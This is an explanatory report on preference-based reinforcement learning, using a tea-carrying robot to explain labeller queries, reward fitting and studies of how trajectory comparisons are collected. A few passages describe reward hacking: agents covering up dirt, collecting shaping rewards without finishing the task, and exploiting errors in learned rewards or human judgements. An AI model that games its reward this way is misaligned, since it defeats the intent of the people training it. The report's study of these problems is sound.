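# Human Paired Comparisons of Policies and of Trajectories in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

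## What exactly do people compare?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act from people's choices between two options. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores every step the system takes, and the system learns by trial and error to make the total score as high as possible. The preference-based variant keeps the trial and error but replaces the hand-written scores with people's choices. People may compare anything from single moves to whole ways of behaving, and what they need to know in order to choose depends on what they are comparing.

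### Basic terms

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of tea from the kitchen to an armchair. The robot is the *agent*, the system that learns. Its *state* at each moment includes where it stands, how far the cup tilts and whether a cat is in the way. It takes an *action*, such as turning left or straightening its wrist, and the next state depends partly on chance. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. At the edge of a rug, for instance, the policy might give 0.9 to driving round it and 0.1 to driving over it. The *policy structure* is the form in which the policy is written, such as a table, a set of rules, a decision tree, a program or the weights of a neural network.

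A *rollout* is one run of the policy, such as the robot's trip from the kitchen to the armchair. A *trajectory*, usually written $\tau$, is the record of alternating states and actions from the start of a rollout to its end. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the robot passes through the doorway. People often watch segments as video clips.

Now suppose a designer did write a reward function that gives 10 points for delivering the cup and subtracts 1 for every ten seconds and 8 for a spill. The *return* is the sum of rewards along one trajectory, so a clean trip of forty seconds has a return of 6 and a trip of the same length with a spill has a return of −2. If every trip takes forty seconds and the robot spills on one in four, the policy's *expected return*, its average over rollouts, is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−2) = 4. A person who watches a single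 trip sees one worth 6 or −2, never 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) writes the return as $R(\tau) = \sum_h \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$ and the expected return as $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; the tea example sets it to 1.

### Why not write the reward down?

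The numbers in the example make a spill exactly as bad as eighty seconds of delay, but no fact about the household supports that trade-off. The choice of numbers matters because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, small changes in a reward function can produce very different behaviour. A designer who has several goals and no known trade-off between them usually tries one set of weights after another and sees what the agent does.

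Some outcomes are very hard to express as a numerical reward. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite a study of cancer treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. An infinite penalty would be closer to what a doctor means, but it breaks the standard algorithms, so someone had to choose a finite number. In their robot football example, a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but hardly anyone could say by how much. People can often rank outcomes that they can't assign numbers to, which is the basic argument for asking them to compare.

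Even a reward with sensible numbers can lead to *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task. Wirth and colleagues describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for removing all the dirt its camera can see, and that can also earn the reward by covering the dirt up. A tea robot whose only reward was a penalty for spills would do best by never picking up the cup. *Reward shaping*, which means adding smaller rewards along the way, can cause a separate problem. A robot that earns points only at the armchair may wander for a very long time before it earns any, so designers also reward it for gripping the cup or getting closer. These smaller rewards can compete with the goal, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that kept collecting them and never finished the task.

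A designer could also demonstrate the task instead of writing a reward, but this requires somebody who can perform it. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) deals with swarms of small robots, where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate one robot's part, but can still rank what the robots do.

Learning from preferences removes the need to invent a numerical reward such as −60, but it does not remove the danger of reward hacking. An agent that learns from people's judgements may learn to exploit the errors in them, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how far human feedback solves this problem.

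### Actions, states, trajectories and policies

A *query* is one question put to a person, called the *labeller*. Older papers use the term "expert", though the labeller often needs no special training.

The smallest query asks the labeller to compare two actions in the same state, such as whether the robot should drive round the rug or over it. Driving over is quicker, but whether it is a mistake depends on what happens to the cup a second later. The labeller therefore has to foresee the consequences, including what the robot will do next, which is why Wirth and colleagues call action preferences demanding. If she foresees them correctly, the learning problem is easy, because the agent only has to take the preferred action in every state. If she chooses what looks better at that instant, her answers are not enough to form a plan, because they don't show how a small advantage at the rug trades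 against a small disadvantage at the door. Fürnkranz and colleagues remove the need for human foresight with an algorithm that tries each action in simulation, follows a fixed policy from there, and compares the resulting trajectories.

When comparing two states, the labeller judges which situation is better to be in, for example the cup standing on the hall table or the cup in the gripper above the rug. According to Wirth and colleagues, preferring the first state is equivalent to claiming that some action there is better than every action available in the second. The labeller no longer has to compare actions, but she must still estimate how things will go from each state. To turn her answers into a policy, the algorithm needs a model of which actions lead to which states.

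Chess players have graded both moves and positions for decades. Fürnkranz and colleagues use annotated games, in which "!" or "?" grades a move and other symbols grade a position ("White is better"). The two grades can differ. An excellent move may still leave a poor position if it was the only way to avert immediate defeat, and a bad move that misses a quick checkmate can leave a winning one. So a preference between actions cannot be treated as a preference between states, even though good moves tend to lead to good positions.

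A labeller who compares two trajectories sees what happened, such as whether the tea arrived and how smooth the ride was. Wirth and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that this is the least demanding kind of preference to give. The harder task falls to the algorithm, which must work out which of several hundred actions made one trip better. Researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. It gets worse when the two trips start differently. If one cup was half empty at the start, a preference for that trip may reflect the easier start rather than better driving. At the end of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting states. Yet in the same year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) successfully trained agents on pairs of segments that generally began in different states,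 though they conceded that this complicates the interpretation of an answer.

Formally, trajectory preferences include preferences between single states or actions, since a state with one action is a trajectory of length one. In practice, though, a labeller who sees only a single step has to predict what would follow, which a full recording would show her.

The largest object people can compare is a whole policy. Ideally, the labeller would know how well each policy performs on average across all the situations it will meet. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag have the robot demonstrate a new policy and ask the expert to rank it against earlier ones. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, object that such a query presupposes knowledge of the policies' expected performance and needs long demonstrations,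 so they ask about pairs of short trajectories from a common state instead. Akrour and colleagues say that the expert need only tell which behaviour is more able to reach the goal. Both descriptions can be right, because the expert watches a demonstration and the algorithm records her answer as a ranking of policies. Treating a preference between demonstrations as a preference between policies is fairly safe in Akrour and colleagues' setting, where the policies are deterministic and run for a fixed time, although the robot's starting position still adds noise. It is much less safe when a policy's results vary more from run to run, as with a robot that spills one cup in four.

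### What "comparing policies" can mean

That exchange shows that the phrase is imprecise. Comparing two policies can mean reading their structure, watching samples of their behaviour, or living with each one for a while, and a person could reach a different verdict each way.

Reading a policy means examining how its decision rule is put together. This is feasible with two small decision trees, and it covers situations that no recording shows. For example, the rule "if the cup is nearly full, slow down" applies whenever the cup is nearly full. With two neural networks, the reader sees only columns of weights. Akrour and colleagues observe that the distance between two networks' weights gives little information about how differently the networks behave. They were choosing a representation for a learning algorithm and did not test human readers, but a person given only the weights would have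 the same poor information.

Labellers can also compare policies by watching one or more rollouts of each, which this report calls *behavioural policy comparison*. Wilson and colleagues note that the labeller and the agent then need no common language, because the labeller only has to recognise differences in physical performance. However, the labeller sees only a sample of each policy's behaviour. A single trip by the robot above, for example, has a three-in-four chance of showing no spill. Repeating the comparison with fresh rollouts gives a *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons in which labellers prefer one policy's rollout to the other's.

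The robot's owner eventually lives with a policy. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also uses a household robot as a running example, one that must learn where its new owners keep things and which habits annoy them. The paper's classification allows feedback on a state, a segment, an episode (one complete run) or the agent's entire behaviour. A week with each robot would expose the owner to situations as often as they really occur, and to irritations that no short clip contains. But a single comparison would take two weeks, and the owner would be comparing the second week with a memory of the first, when there may have been no guests and no broken lift.

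In most of the research, people compare behavior they have watched. Wirth and colleagues found in 2017 that trajectory preferences were the most widely used kind of preference. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the most common query since then has been a comparison of two trajectory segments.

### From choices to scores

An answer to a query carries no number, but most methods turn the answers back into numbers. They assume that each trajectory has a hidden score, $U(\tau)$, and that the labeller tends to choose the one with the higher score. The usual form of this assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

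$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(U(\tau_1)-U(\tau_2))\bigr)}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the score of $\tau_1$ is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In their method, a segment's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

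The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score describes a more consistent labeller. The labeller's consistency therefore sets the unit of the scale, and there is no reason for the scores to match the points anyone would assign to spills and seconds.

The *learned reward* is a function, now usually a neural network, fitted to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this model. The agent then trains on it as it would on a hand-written reward. Wirth and colleagues prefer the name "utility function" because it need not reproduce what the labeller has in mind, as long as both lead to the same best policy.

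The model makes two assumptions that people may not satisfy. First, it assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the hidden scores grows. If the points in the tea example were the hidden scores, a clean trip would beat a spilled one by 8, and the formula would predict about three wrong answers in ten thousand. Christiano and colleagues did not expect their labellers to be that reliable, so they added a 10% chance that an answer is random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the probability of a correct choice levels off at 95% however large the gap. Second, the model assumes that any two trajectories can be scored on one scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues drop this assumption and let some pairs remain incomparable, as when one trip is faster, the other spills less, and the labeller has no view on which matters more.

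### A short history

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Akrour's group had an expert rank the policies of small robots, and estimated that the expert could give a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings before the effort became too great. Cheng's group worked on action preferences, and Fürnkranz and colleagues extended that work in 2012. The same year, Wilson and colleagues introduced comparisons between pairs of short trajectories from a common state, though a program played the expert in their experiments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought deep learning to the method, showing clips of one to two seconds to people without expertise and training neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much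 human time. Researchers then applied the method to language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and labellers compared two pieces of text instead of two clips. The terms "state" and "action" still apply to text. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a summarisation method in which the state is the summary so far and an action adds a sentence to it. Paired comparison has since become so common in work on language models that, as Metz and colleagues remark, many people take "human feedback" to mean only preferences.

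## How are comparisons of trajectories collected?

In most methods, people answer queries while the agent is still learning. The agent practises for a while, a labeller judges some of its behaviour, and the agent practises again with a learned reward updated with her answers. She can only judge what the agent has done, so the results depend heavily on which pieces of behaviour the designer shows her, how they are paired, and which answers she can give.

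### The query loop

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out a typical version of the procedure as pseudocode. For the tea robot it would go like this:

1. *Generate rollouts.* The robot makes a number of trips with its current policy and records each trajectory.
2. *Cut segments.* The algorithm cuts short pieces of equal length out of the trajectories.
3. *Choose a pair.* It picks two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, for the labeller to compare.
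4. *Show it.* The labeller watches both, usually as video clips.
5. *Record the answer.* The algorithm stores the two segments with a number $\mu$, which is 1 if she prefers $\sigma_1$, 0 if she prefers $\sigma_2$ and ½ if she finds them equally good.
6. *Fit the learned reward* to all the answers stored so far.
7. *Improve the policy* by ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward.
8. *Repeat* from step 1 with the improved policy.

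Christiano and colleagues run the policy, collect comparisons and fit the learned reward at the same time, so that no process has to wait for another. In an experiment with human labellers, Cao and colleagues instead asked 20 queries after every 10,000 steps of training and stopped after 200,000 steps, for a total of 400 queries. After each round, their program also recalculates the reward of every step in the robot's memory, because the old values came from an outdated learned reward.

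Asking all the questions at the start would be simpler but less informative, because an untrained robot's trips are nearly all bad and comparing them reveals little about what separates a good trip from an excellent one. As the robot improves, it also reaches situations that no labeller has judged, where the learned reward may be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting answers throughout training improved the results and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. However, people then have to be available for as long as training lasts. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working *offline*, collecting every comparison beforehand from recorded behaviour and then training the policy without new rollouts. This only works if the recordings already contain some good behaviour.

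### Fitting the learned reward

To fit the learned reward $\hat r$, the algorithm adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, where $P$ is the probability of an answer under the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Bigl[\mu \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\Bigr]$$

This is the *negative log-likelihood* of the answers. An answer adds 0.01 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 1%.

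Suppose the tea robot's learned reward depends on only two features, the metres the robot gains towards the armchair ($x_1$) and the centilitres of tea it spills ($x_2$), so that $U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. So far the weights are $w = (1, 0)$, so spills don't affect the reward. In segment A the robot gains 3 metres and spills 1 centilitre. In segment B it gains 2 metres and spills nothing. The scores are 3 and 2, so the model's probability that B is preferred is $1/(1+e) = 0.27$. The labeller prefers B, and the loss is 1.31.

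*Gradient descent* reduces the loss by moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. For a linear reward the step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\mu - P)\,(x_B - x_A)$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of B, $\mu$ is 1 because she chose B, and $\alpha$ is a step size, here 0.5. Since $x_B - x_A = (-1, -1)$, both weights fall by 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37, to $(0.63, -0.37)$. The model now gives B a probability of 0.43, and the loss is down to 0.84. The factor $\mu - P$ makes a surprising answer count for more than an expected one. Had the labeller said "equal", $\mu$ would have been ½ and both weights would have fallen by only 0.12.

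The robot's reward now penalises spilled tea, but it also gives progress less weight than before, although nobody objected to progress. A and B differ by one unit in each feature, so her answer fits a dislike of spills just as well as a dislike of getting to the armchair. Another comparison can separate the two explanations. If she prefers a clean segment that gains 3 metres to a clean one that gains 1, the same rule raises the progress weight to 0.85 and leaves the spill weight alone. After many passes over both answers, a centilitre of spilled tea lowers the reward by more than a metre of progress raises it. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, because a wider reward gap between the segments in each pair always fits these two answers better. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights and adjust its strength using answers that they hold back from the fitting.

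A neural network learns from the same loss but has many thousands of weights instead of two. Wirth and colleagues list some older methods that use a *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the preferred segment's lead in score. This loss falls to zero once the lead reaches 1, so a larger lead doesn't reduce it further.

### What the labeller sees

A full trajectory shows the labeller the outcome, but watching two forty-second trips one after the other takes eighty seconds. In that time, the labellers of Christiano and colleagues answered about twenty queries about short clips. Judging a clip took them hardly longer than judging a single state, and the answers were significantly more useful for learning than answers about single states. Taranovic and colleagues also say that people find long trajectories hard to judge reliably, though they did not measure this. However, a segment may stop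 just before the spill, which raises the separate question of what people then base their judgement on.

Pairs that begin in the same state are fairer, but the designer has to return the robot to exactly the same position, which can be hard even in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simulated robot with many joints has so many possible states that one picked at random would usually be unreachable, so their segments generally began in different states. Some methods compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. Wirth and colleagues note that this only makes sense if the two are directly comparable, for example because they start in the same state.

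The labeller can watch the two clips side by side, which divides her attention, or one after the other, which makes her compare the second clip with her memory of the first. Taranovic and colleagues put the two videos next to each other and gave each its own play, pause and stop buttons, so a labeller could watch them together or in turn. Cao and colleagues also showed two animations side by side, and their labellers answered with the left or right arrow key. Neither group compared side-by-side with sequential viewing. In *CRED*, a study of how to choose good queries, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew each trajectory as arrows over a picture of the scene instead of showing video. The labeller can see a whole route at a glance this way, but she can't see whether the robot jerked or hesitated.

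Cao and colleagues printed each segment's cumulative reward above its animation as a "soft reference". Labellers could pick the larger number, so their answers are weaker evidence of what people can judge by watching. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead hid the predicted rewards to avoid influencing the user.

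### Allowing "equal" and "cannot tell"

Christiano and colleagues let people choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. An "equal" answer enters the loss with $\mu$ = ½ and pulls the two scores together. The algorithm discards pairs that the labeller cannot compare, which keeps guesses out of the data. But if she gives this answer whenever she has to weigh speed against spills, the learned reward gets no information about that trade-off, which the designer also found hard. Wirth and colleagues describe a method that records both "equal" and "cannot compare" as an even chance, which treats a labeller who is torn between two trips as if she were indifferent.

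Taranovic and colleagues made people choose one of the two clips, and Cao and colleagues asked volunteers to avoid ties. A forced choice gives the algorithm an answer to every query. When many people judge the same pair, a near-tie does little harm, because their answers split roughly in half and the fitted scores are close. With one labeller and one answer per pair, a near-tie counts as much as a clear preference. In the worked example, a reluctant choice of B moves the weights three times as far as "equal" would have.

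Too many ties would also be a problem. In Atari games where points are rare, two short clips often contain no points, and the scripted labeller that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison then answered "equal". They found that these answers were still informative as long as they were not too common.

### Choosing the pair

A hundred segments make 4,950 possible pairs, so people compare only a small fraction of them. The simplest way to choose which pairs to show is at random. Taranovic and colleagues split their pool of segments in half and drew one segment from each half. Random choice needs no computation and no learned reward, but it uses many queries on pairs whose answer the algorithm could have predicted.

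Christiano and colleagues choose pairs for which learned rewards give different predictions. They fit several learned rewards, each on a different random sample of the stored answers, and use each one to predict the labeller's choice for a large number of candidate pairs. The pairs whose predictions have the highest variance go to the labeller. Suppose three learned rewards give segment A a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They can't all be right, so the labeller's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, the predictions don't differ, and the method passes over the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it made the results worse. Kompatscher and colleagues, who use the same idea, add that disagreement shows where the learned rewards are uncertain but not how valuable an answer would be.

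A more principled choice is the pair with the highest *expected information*. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights $w$, called its belief, and works out how much an answer $a$ would reduce its uncertainty on average:

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_a[H(w \mid a)] = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(a \mid w)]$$

$H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. Tung and colleagues use the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is the same quantity rearranged. Suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to the robot's owner minding only spills and minding only delay, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A query could compare a fast, messy trip with a slow, clean one. If either kind of owner would give the expected answer 90% of the time, the query provides 0.53 bits of information. If the two trips were equally fast and equally clean, the answer would also be unpredictable,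 but either kind of owner would choose at random, so the query would provide no information.

The last term of the formula also explains why informative questions can be easy to answer. It subtracts the uncertainty that would remain in the answer even if the person's preferences were known exactly, and this uncertainty is large when the person finds the choice hard. Tung and colleagues took the objective from *Asking Easy Questions*, a 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues. An easy question is still informative only if the algorithm can't already predict the answer. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. If people only tell it that standing is better than lying on the ground, it learns to stand still. It also needs to be told that crawling forward is better than lying still.

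### The CRED study

CRED generates new trajectories to compare, so it isn't limited to the best pair in a fixed set of recordings. It draws possible sets of weights from its belief, keeps a few that differ strongly from one another, and computes the best trajectory for each. If one set of weights penalises grass and another penalises distance, the two trajectories will probably take different routes. CRED then calculates the expected information of every pair and shows the pair with the most. It also tries out imaginary maps with different surfaces and looks for the one that yields the most informative pair, because trajectories that never come near grass can't be used to learn whether a delivery robot's owner minds grass. This takes a lot of computing, since every candidate map requires a new search for trajectories. The designer must also name the relevant features in advance.

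Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 20 to 39 on a university campus. Each participant tried three ways of choosing queries, in random order: CRED, pairs of random trajectories in random surroundings, and pairs from a robot that followed the algorithm's current best guess with some random exploration. Participants answered six queries per task. One task was to carry a cup across a cluttered table, and the other was to deliver food through a network of streets. The researchers told participants to prefer trajectories in which the cup did not pass over electronics and the delivery robot avoided asphalt roads, so they could compare each learned reward with a set of weights they had fixed beforehand.

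After each method, the participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how easy it had been to choose. The table gives the medians.

| | CRED | Random trajectories | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the fixed reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the fixed reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
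| Ease of choosing (higher is better) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences between CRED and the other two methods were statistically significant, except when its correlation was compared with that of random trajectories in the table task. Random trajectories had done well in the street task with simulated users. They did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wide variety of routes, but people found them harder to interpret. Experiments with simulated users cannot detect this problem, because a simulated user can compute a score for any trajectory.

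Workload is rarely measured in this field, but these measurements only compare three ways of choosing trajectory queries. Participants didn't compare single actions or read a policy, so the ratings don't show that trajectories are easier to judge than either. Participants also applied a given rule to a still picture, which is probably less work than forming their own preference between two videos.

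### Two collections, nine years apart

Christiano and colleagues' collection of 2017 became the model for much of what followed. Taranovic and colleagues ran theirs in a very different way.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Taranovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | contractors | ten people other than the researchers |
| Tasks | eight simulated robotics tasks, and Atari games | pressing a button and opening a door with a simulated robot arm |
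| Clip length | 1 to 2 seconds | 64 time steps in the main experiments |
| Comparisons | 700 per robotics task | 50 per labeller and task, 500 per task in all |
| Choice of pairs | disagreement among learned rewards | random |
| Possible answers | either clip, equal, cannot compare | either clip |
| Timing | during training | before training |

The contractors in the 2017 study read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so 700 answers took between 35 minutes and an hour. The experiments with human labellers each needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the rest was scored with the learned reward. With about an hour of answers, the researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which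 they had no reward function.

Taranovic and colleagues could manage with 50 answers because their labellers had less to teach. In 2017 the agents began with random movements, whereas the 2026 recordings came from four policies of increasing skill, which opened the door in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts. A policy that imitated all the recordings, good and bad, succeeded 74% of the time. With the labellers' answers, the two versions of PAWS reached 82% and 86%. On the button task, imitation alone succeeded 45% of the time, and PAWS 56% to 57%. The answers helped the algorithm pick out the better parts of existing behaviour, which is a smaller task than producing a backflip from random movements.

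The two studies also differ in whose preferences the agent learns. Taranovic and colleagues trained ten policies per task, each on one person's 50 answers, so the spread in their results includes differences between people.

### Showing groups instead of pairs

A labeller who judges 700 pairs sees each one in isolation and can't choose the next. Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that shows her an overview of the behaviours and lets her choose which to compare. Half of the screen is a circular chart that places similar behaviours next to each other, in nested clusters. When she clicks on two clusters, their videos appear as two groups in the other half. She can remove a video that doesn't fit or move it to the other group, and then she says which group is closer to the behaviour she wants. Lines across the chart connect behaviours she has already compared, and grey lines suggest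 new comparisons for which several learned rewards predict different preferences.

The loss is still computed on pairs, so the program converts each answer into pairs. If the user prefers a group of six videos to a group of four, the program stores only six of the 24 possible pairs across the two groups, enough for every video to appear at least once. When the researchers stored all the pairs, the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

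Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairs, for 21 minutes each. They trained a simulated hopping robot under a fixed rule that put moving to the right first and used height to break ties. With groups, they produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, but that figure counts stored pairs rather than judgements, and one judgement about two groups can yield six pairs. The policies trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for ordinary pairs, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

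Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but ordinary pairs as easier to use. The participant who trained the study's best policy did so with groups, but still called ordinary pairs "less cognitively demanding". Groups therefore saved time per stored answer but took more mental effort per judgement.

Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations to find the source of the benefit. When all methods had the same limit on stored pairs, groups selected by the algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups selected by a simulated user did best, though not significantly better than pairs. So most of the advantage seems to come from storing more pairs, and perhaps some from the freedom to choose. But the simulated user chose using the true rewards, which a real user would have to estimate by eye.

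### Finding the steps that earned the preference

Whichever interface the labeller uses, the algorithm still has to solve the temporal credit assignment problem, because her answers don't score individual steps. For example, if a three-step clip has a total score of 3, the learned reward might give its steps 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 3. The predicted answer and the loss depend only on the total, so they are the same in all three cases. But the robot learns from the values of individual steps, so it would learn different things in each case.

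More comparisons help because the same doorway appears in other clips, next to different steps, but fifty answers don't narrow down the possible step scores very far. Wirth and colleagues describe some older methods that avoid this problem by scoring a whole trajectory from a few summary features. Another approach needs fewer answers because it assumes that every step contributed equally, but this is false in many tasks. Even the usual method, which adds up a score for each step, assumes that the labeller judges each step by the state and action alone. If she notices something that the robot's sensors miss, no assignment of scores to steps will reproduce her judgement.

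Taranovic and colleagues measured how much assigning credit to the wrong steps can harm a policy. They trained a model on 500 comparisons of whole segments per task, answered by a program, and then improved a policy using either the model's scores for single steps or its scores for whole segments. Averaged over ten robot-arm tasks, policies trained on single-step scores succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, and those trained on whole-segment scores 78%. In a separate test, they kept the same model and shortened the segments it scored. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 64% with 8.

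PAWS therefore assigns credit to whole segments rather than individual steps. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving more weight to segments with higher scores and the same weight to every step within a segment. This suits recordings from four policies that were each fairly consistent, because a segment from a skilled policy is mostly good throughout. As Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge, it works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. If the tea robot steers round the cat and then tips the cup, the policy learns to imitate the steering and the spill equally.

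## Why are people shown behaviour instead of a policy's structure?

In all the methods described so far, the labeller watches what the robot did and never sees the policy it followed. One reason is that most trained policies are neural networks, and nobody can judge a robot by reading its network's weights. The other reason, which would apply even to a short and readable policy, is that people presumably find it easier to judge what happened than to work out what a policy will lead to. This second reason is plausible, but researchers have argued for it much more than they have tested it.

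### The "least demanding" claim

Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences "arguably the least demanding" kind because the labeller can evaluate outcomes directly instead of predicting them. She can look at the movement, for instance whether the robot went straight to the goal or jerked its way there, or check how often it passed through states she knows to be good. They add that designers usually want to keep complexity away from the expert, even if this makes the algorithm's task harder.

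Abdelkareem and colleagues repeated the claim in 2024 and added that short segments reduce the effort further, but they didn't measure anyone's time, errors or fatigue either. The reasoning covers only one source of effort, the need to foresee consequences. Watching behaviour also takes time, and a person who already knows the consequences gains little from seeing them. A strong chess player can probably grade a single move faster than she can replay two games and decide which White played better.

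Both surveys compare trajectories with actions and states, not with the structure of a policy. But the argument easily extends to policies, because a person who reads a policy must predict even more than a person who compares two actions.

### From a rule to its results

Suppose the tea robot's owner can choose between two rules. Rule A is "drive over the rug if the cup is at most half full, otherwise go round it". Rule B is "always go round". Both are perfectly clear, but to find out which one suits her better she has to work out four things:

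1. *Which states will arise.* She needs to know how often the cup is at most half full. Say this happens on 30% of trips.
2. *What the rule does in each state.* On those trips, A crosses the rug and B goes round. On all other trips the two rules agree.
3. *How the world responds.* Say that crossing the rug saves twenty seconds but causes a spill one time in ten.
4. *How the results add up.* If twenty seconds are worth 2 points and a spill costs 8, as in the earlier example, crossing gains 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points on average. A therefore beats B by 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 points per trip.

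On a more slippery rug, where crossing causes a spill three times in ten, each crossing loses 0.4 points and B scores 0.12 points more per trip. The rules are worded the same in both cases. The owner can work out the second step from that wording but needs other information for the rest.

The same holds for any policy. Wirth and colleagues write the probability that a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$ as a product, and the expected return is an average weighted by these probabilities:

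$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state and $\delta$ the probability of each next state. A policy's structure contains only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, while $\mu$ and $\delta$ describe the kitchen, the rug and the cat. The sum can also have an enormous number of terms. If two next states are possible at each of forty steps, even a deterministic policy has $2^{40}$ possible trajectories from a single starting state, or about 1.1 trillion. A rollout samples one of them with the correct probability, without anyone having to know $\mu$ or $\delta$.

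Rules A and B do the same thing whenever the cup is more than half full, so the owner would learn nothing about which is better from about seven in ten pairs of trips. She would have to watch quite a few pairs to see the difference.

### A million policies for ten states

Even a tiny world allows many policies. With ten states and four actions, a deterministic policy is a table of ten rows, each holding one of the four actions. There are $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 such tables. An eleventh state would raise the number to more than four million.

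A single table of this size is easy to read, but there are too many tables for anyone to go through them all. A reader also can't judge a table one row at a time, because whether "turn left" is a good entry in the third row depends on where the other rows take the robot afterwards.

Many of the tables also produce identical behaviour. If the robot always starts in the kitchen and its policy takes it through only four of the ten states, the other six rows are never used. So $4^6$ = 4,096 different tables lead to exactly the same trips.

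Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use a similar redundancy to shorten policies. They convert trained networks into decision trees, in which a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state ends in an action. If both answers to a question lead to the same action ("Is the floor wet? If yes, slow down. If no, slow down."), their program deletes the question. The tree gets smaller but the policy behaves exactly as before, so a person comparing the two trees would see a difference that no trajectory could show.

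The opposite can also happen. Suppose somebody changes one row of the table so that the robot turns back into the hall whenever it reaches the living-room door. Nine of the ten rows are still correct, but the robot now shuttles between the hall and the door and never delivers any tea.

Ringer and Tokic observed something like this when they later removed branches that did affect the policy's choices. In most of their tasks, performance held up at first and then fell sharply. In a simulated lunar landing task, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average return only from 237 to 206, but removing one more leaf lowered it to 168. Returns varied widely between runs, so chance may explain part of that last drop. Still, it would be hard to tell from looking at the 32-leaf and 31-leaf trees that one policy might land noticeably worse.

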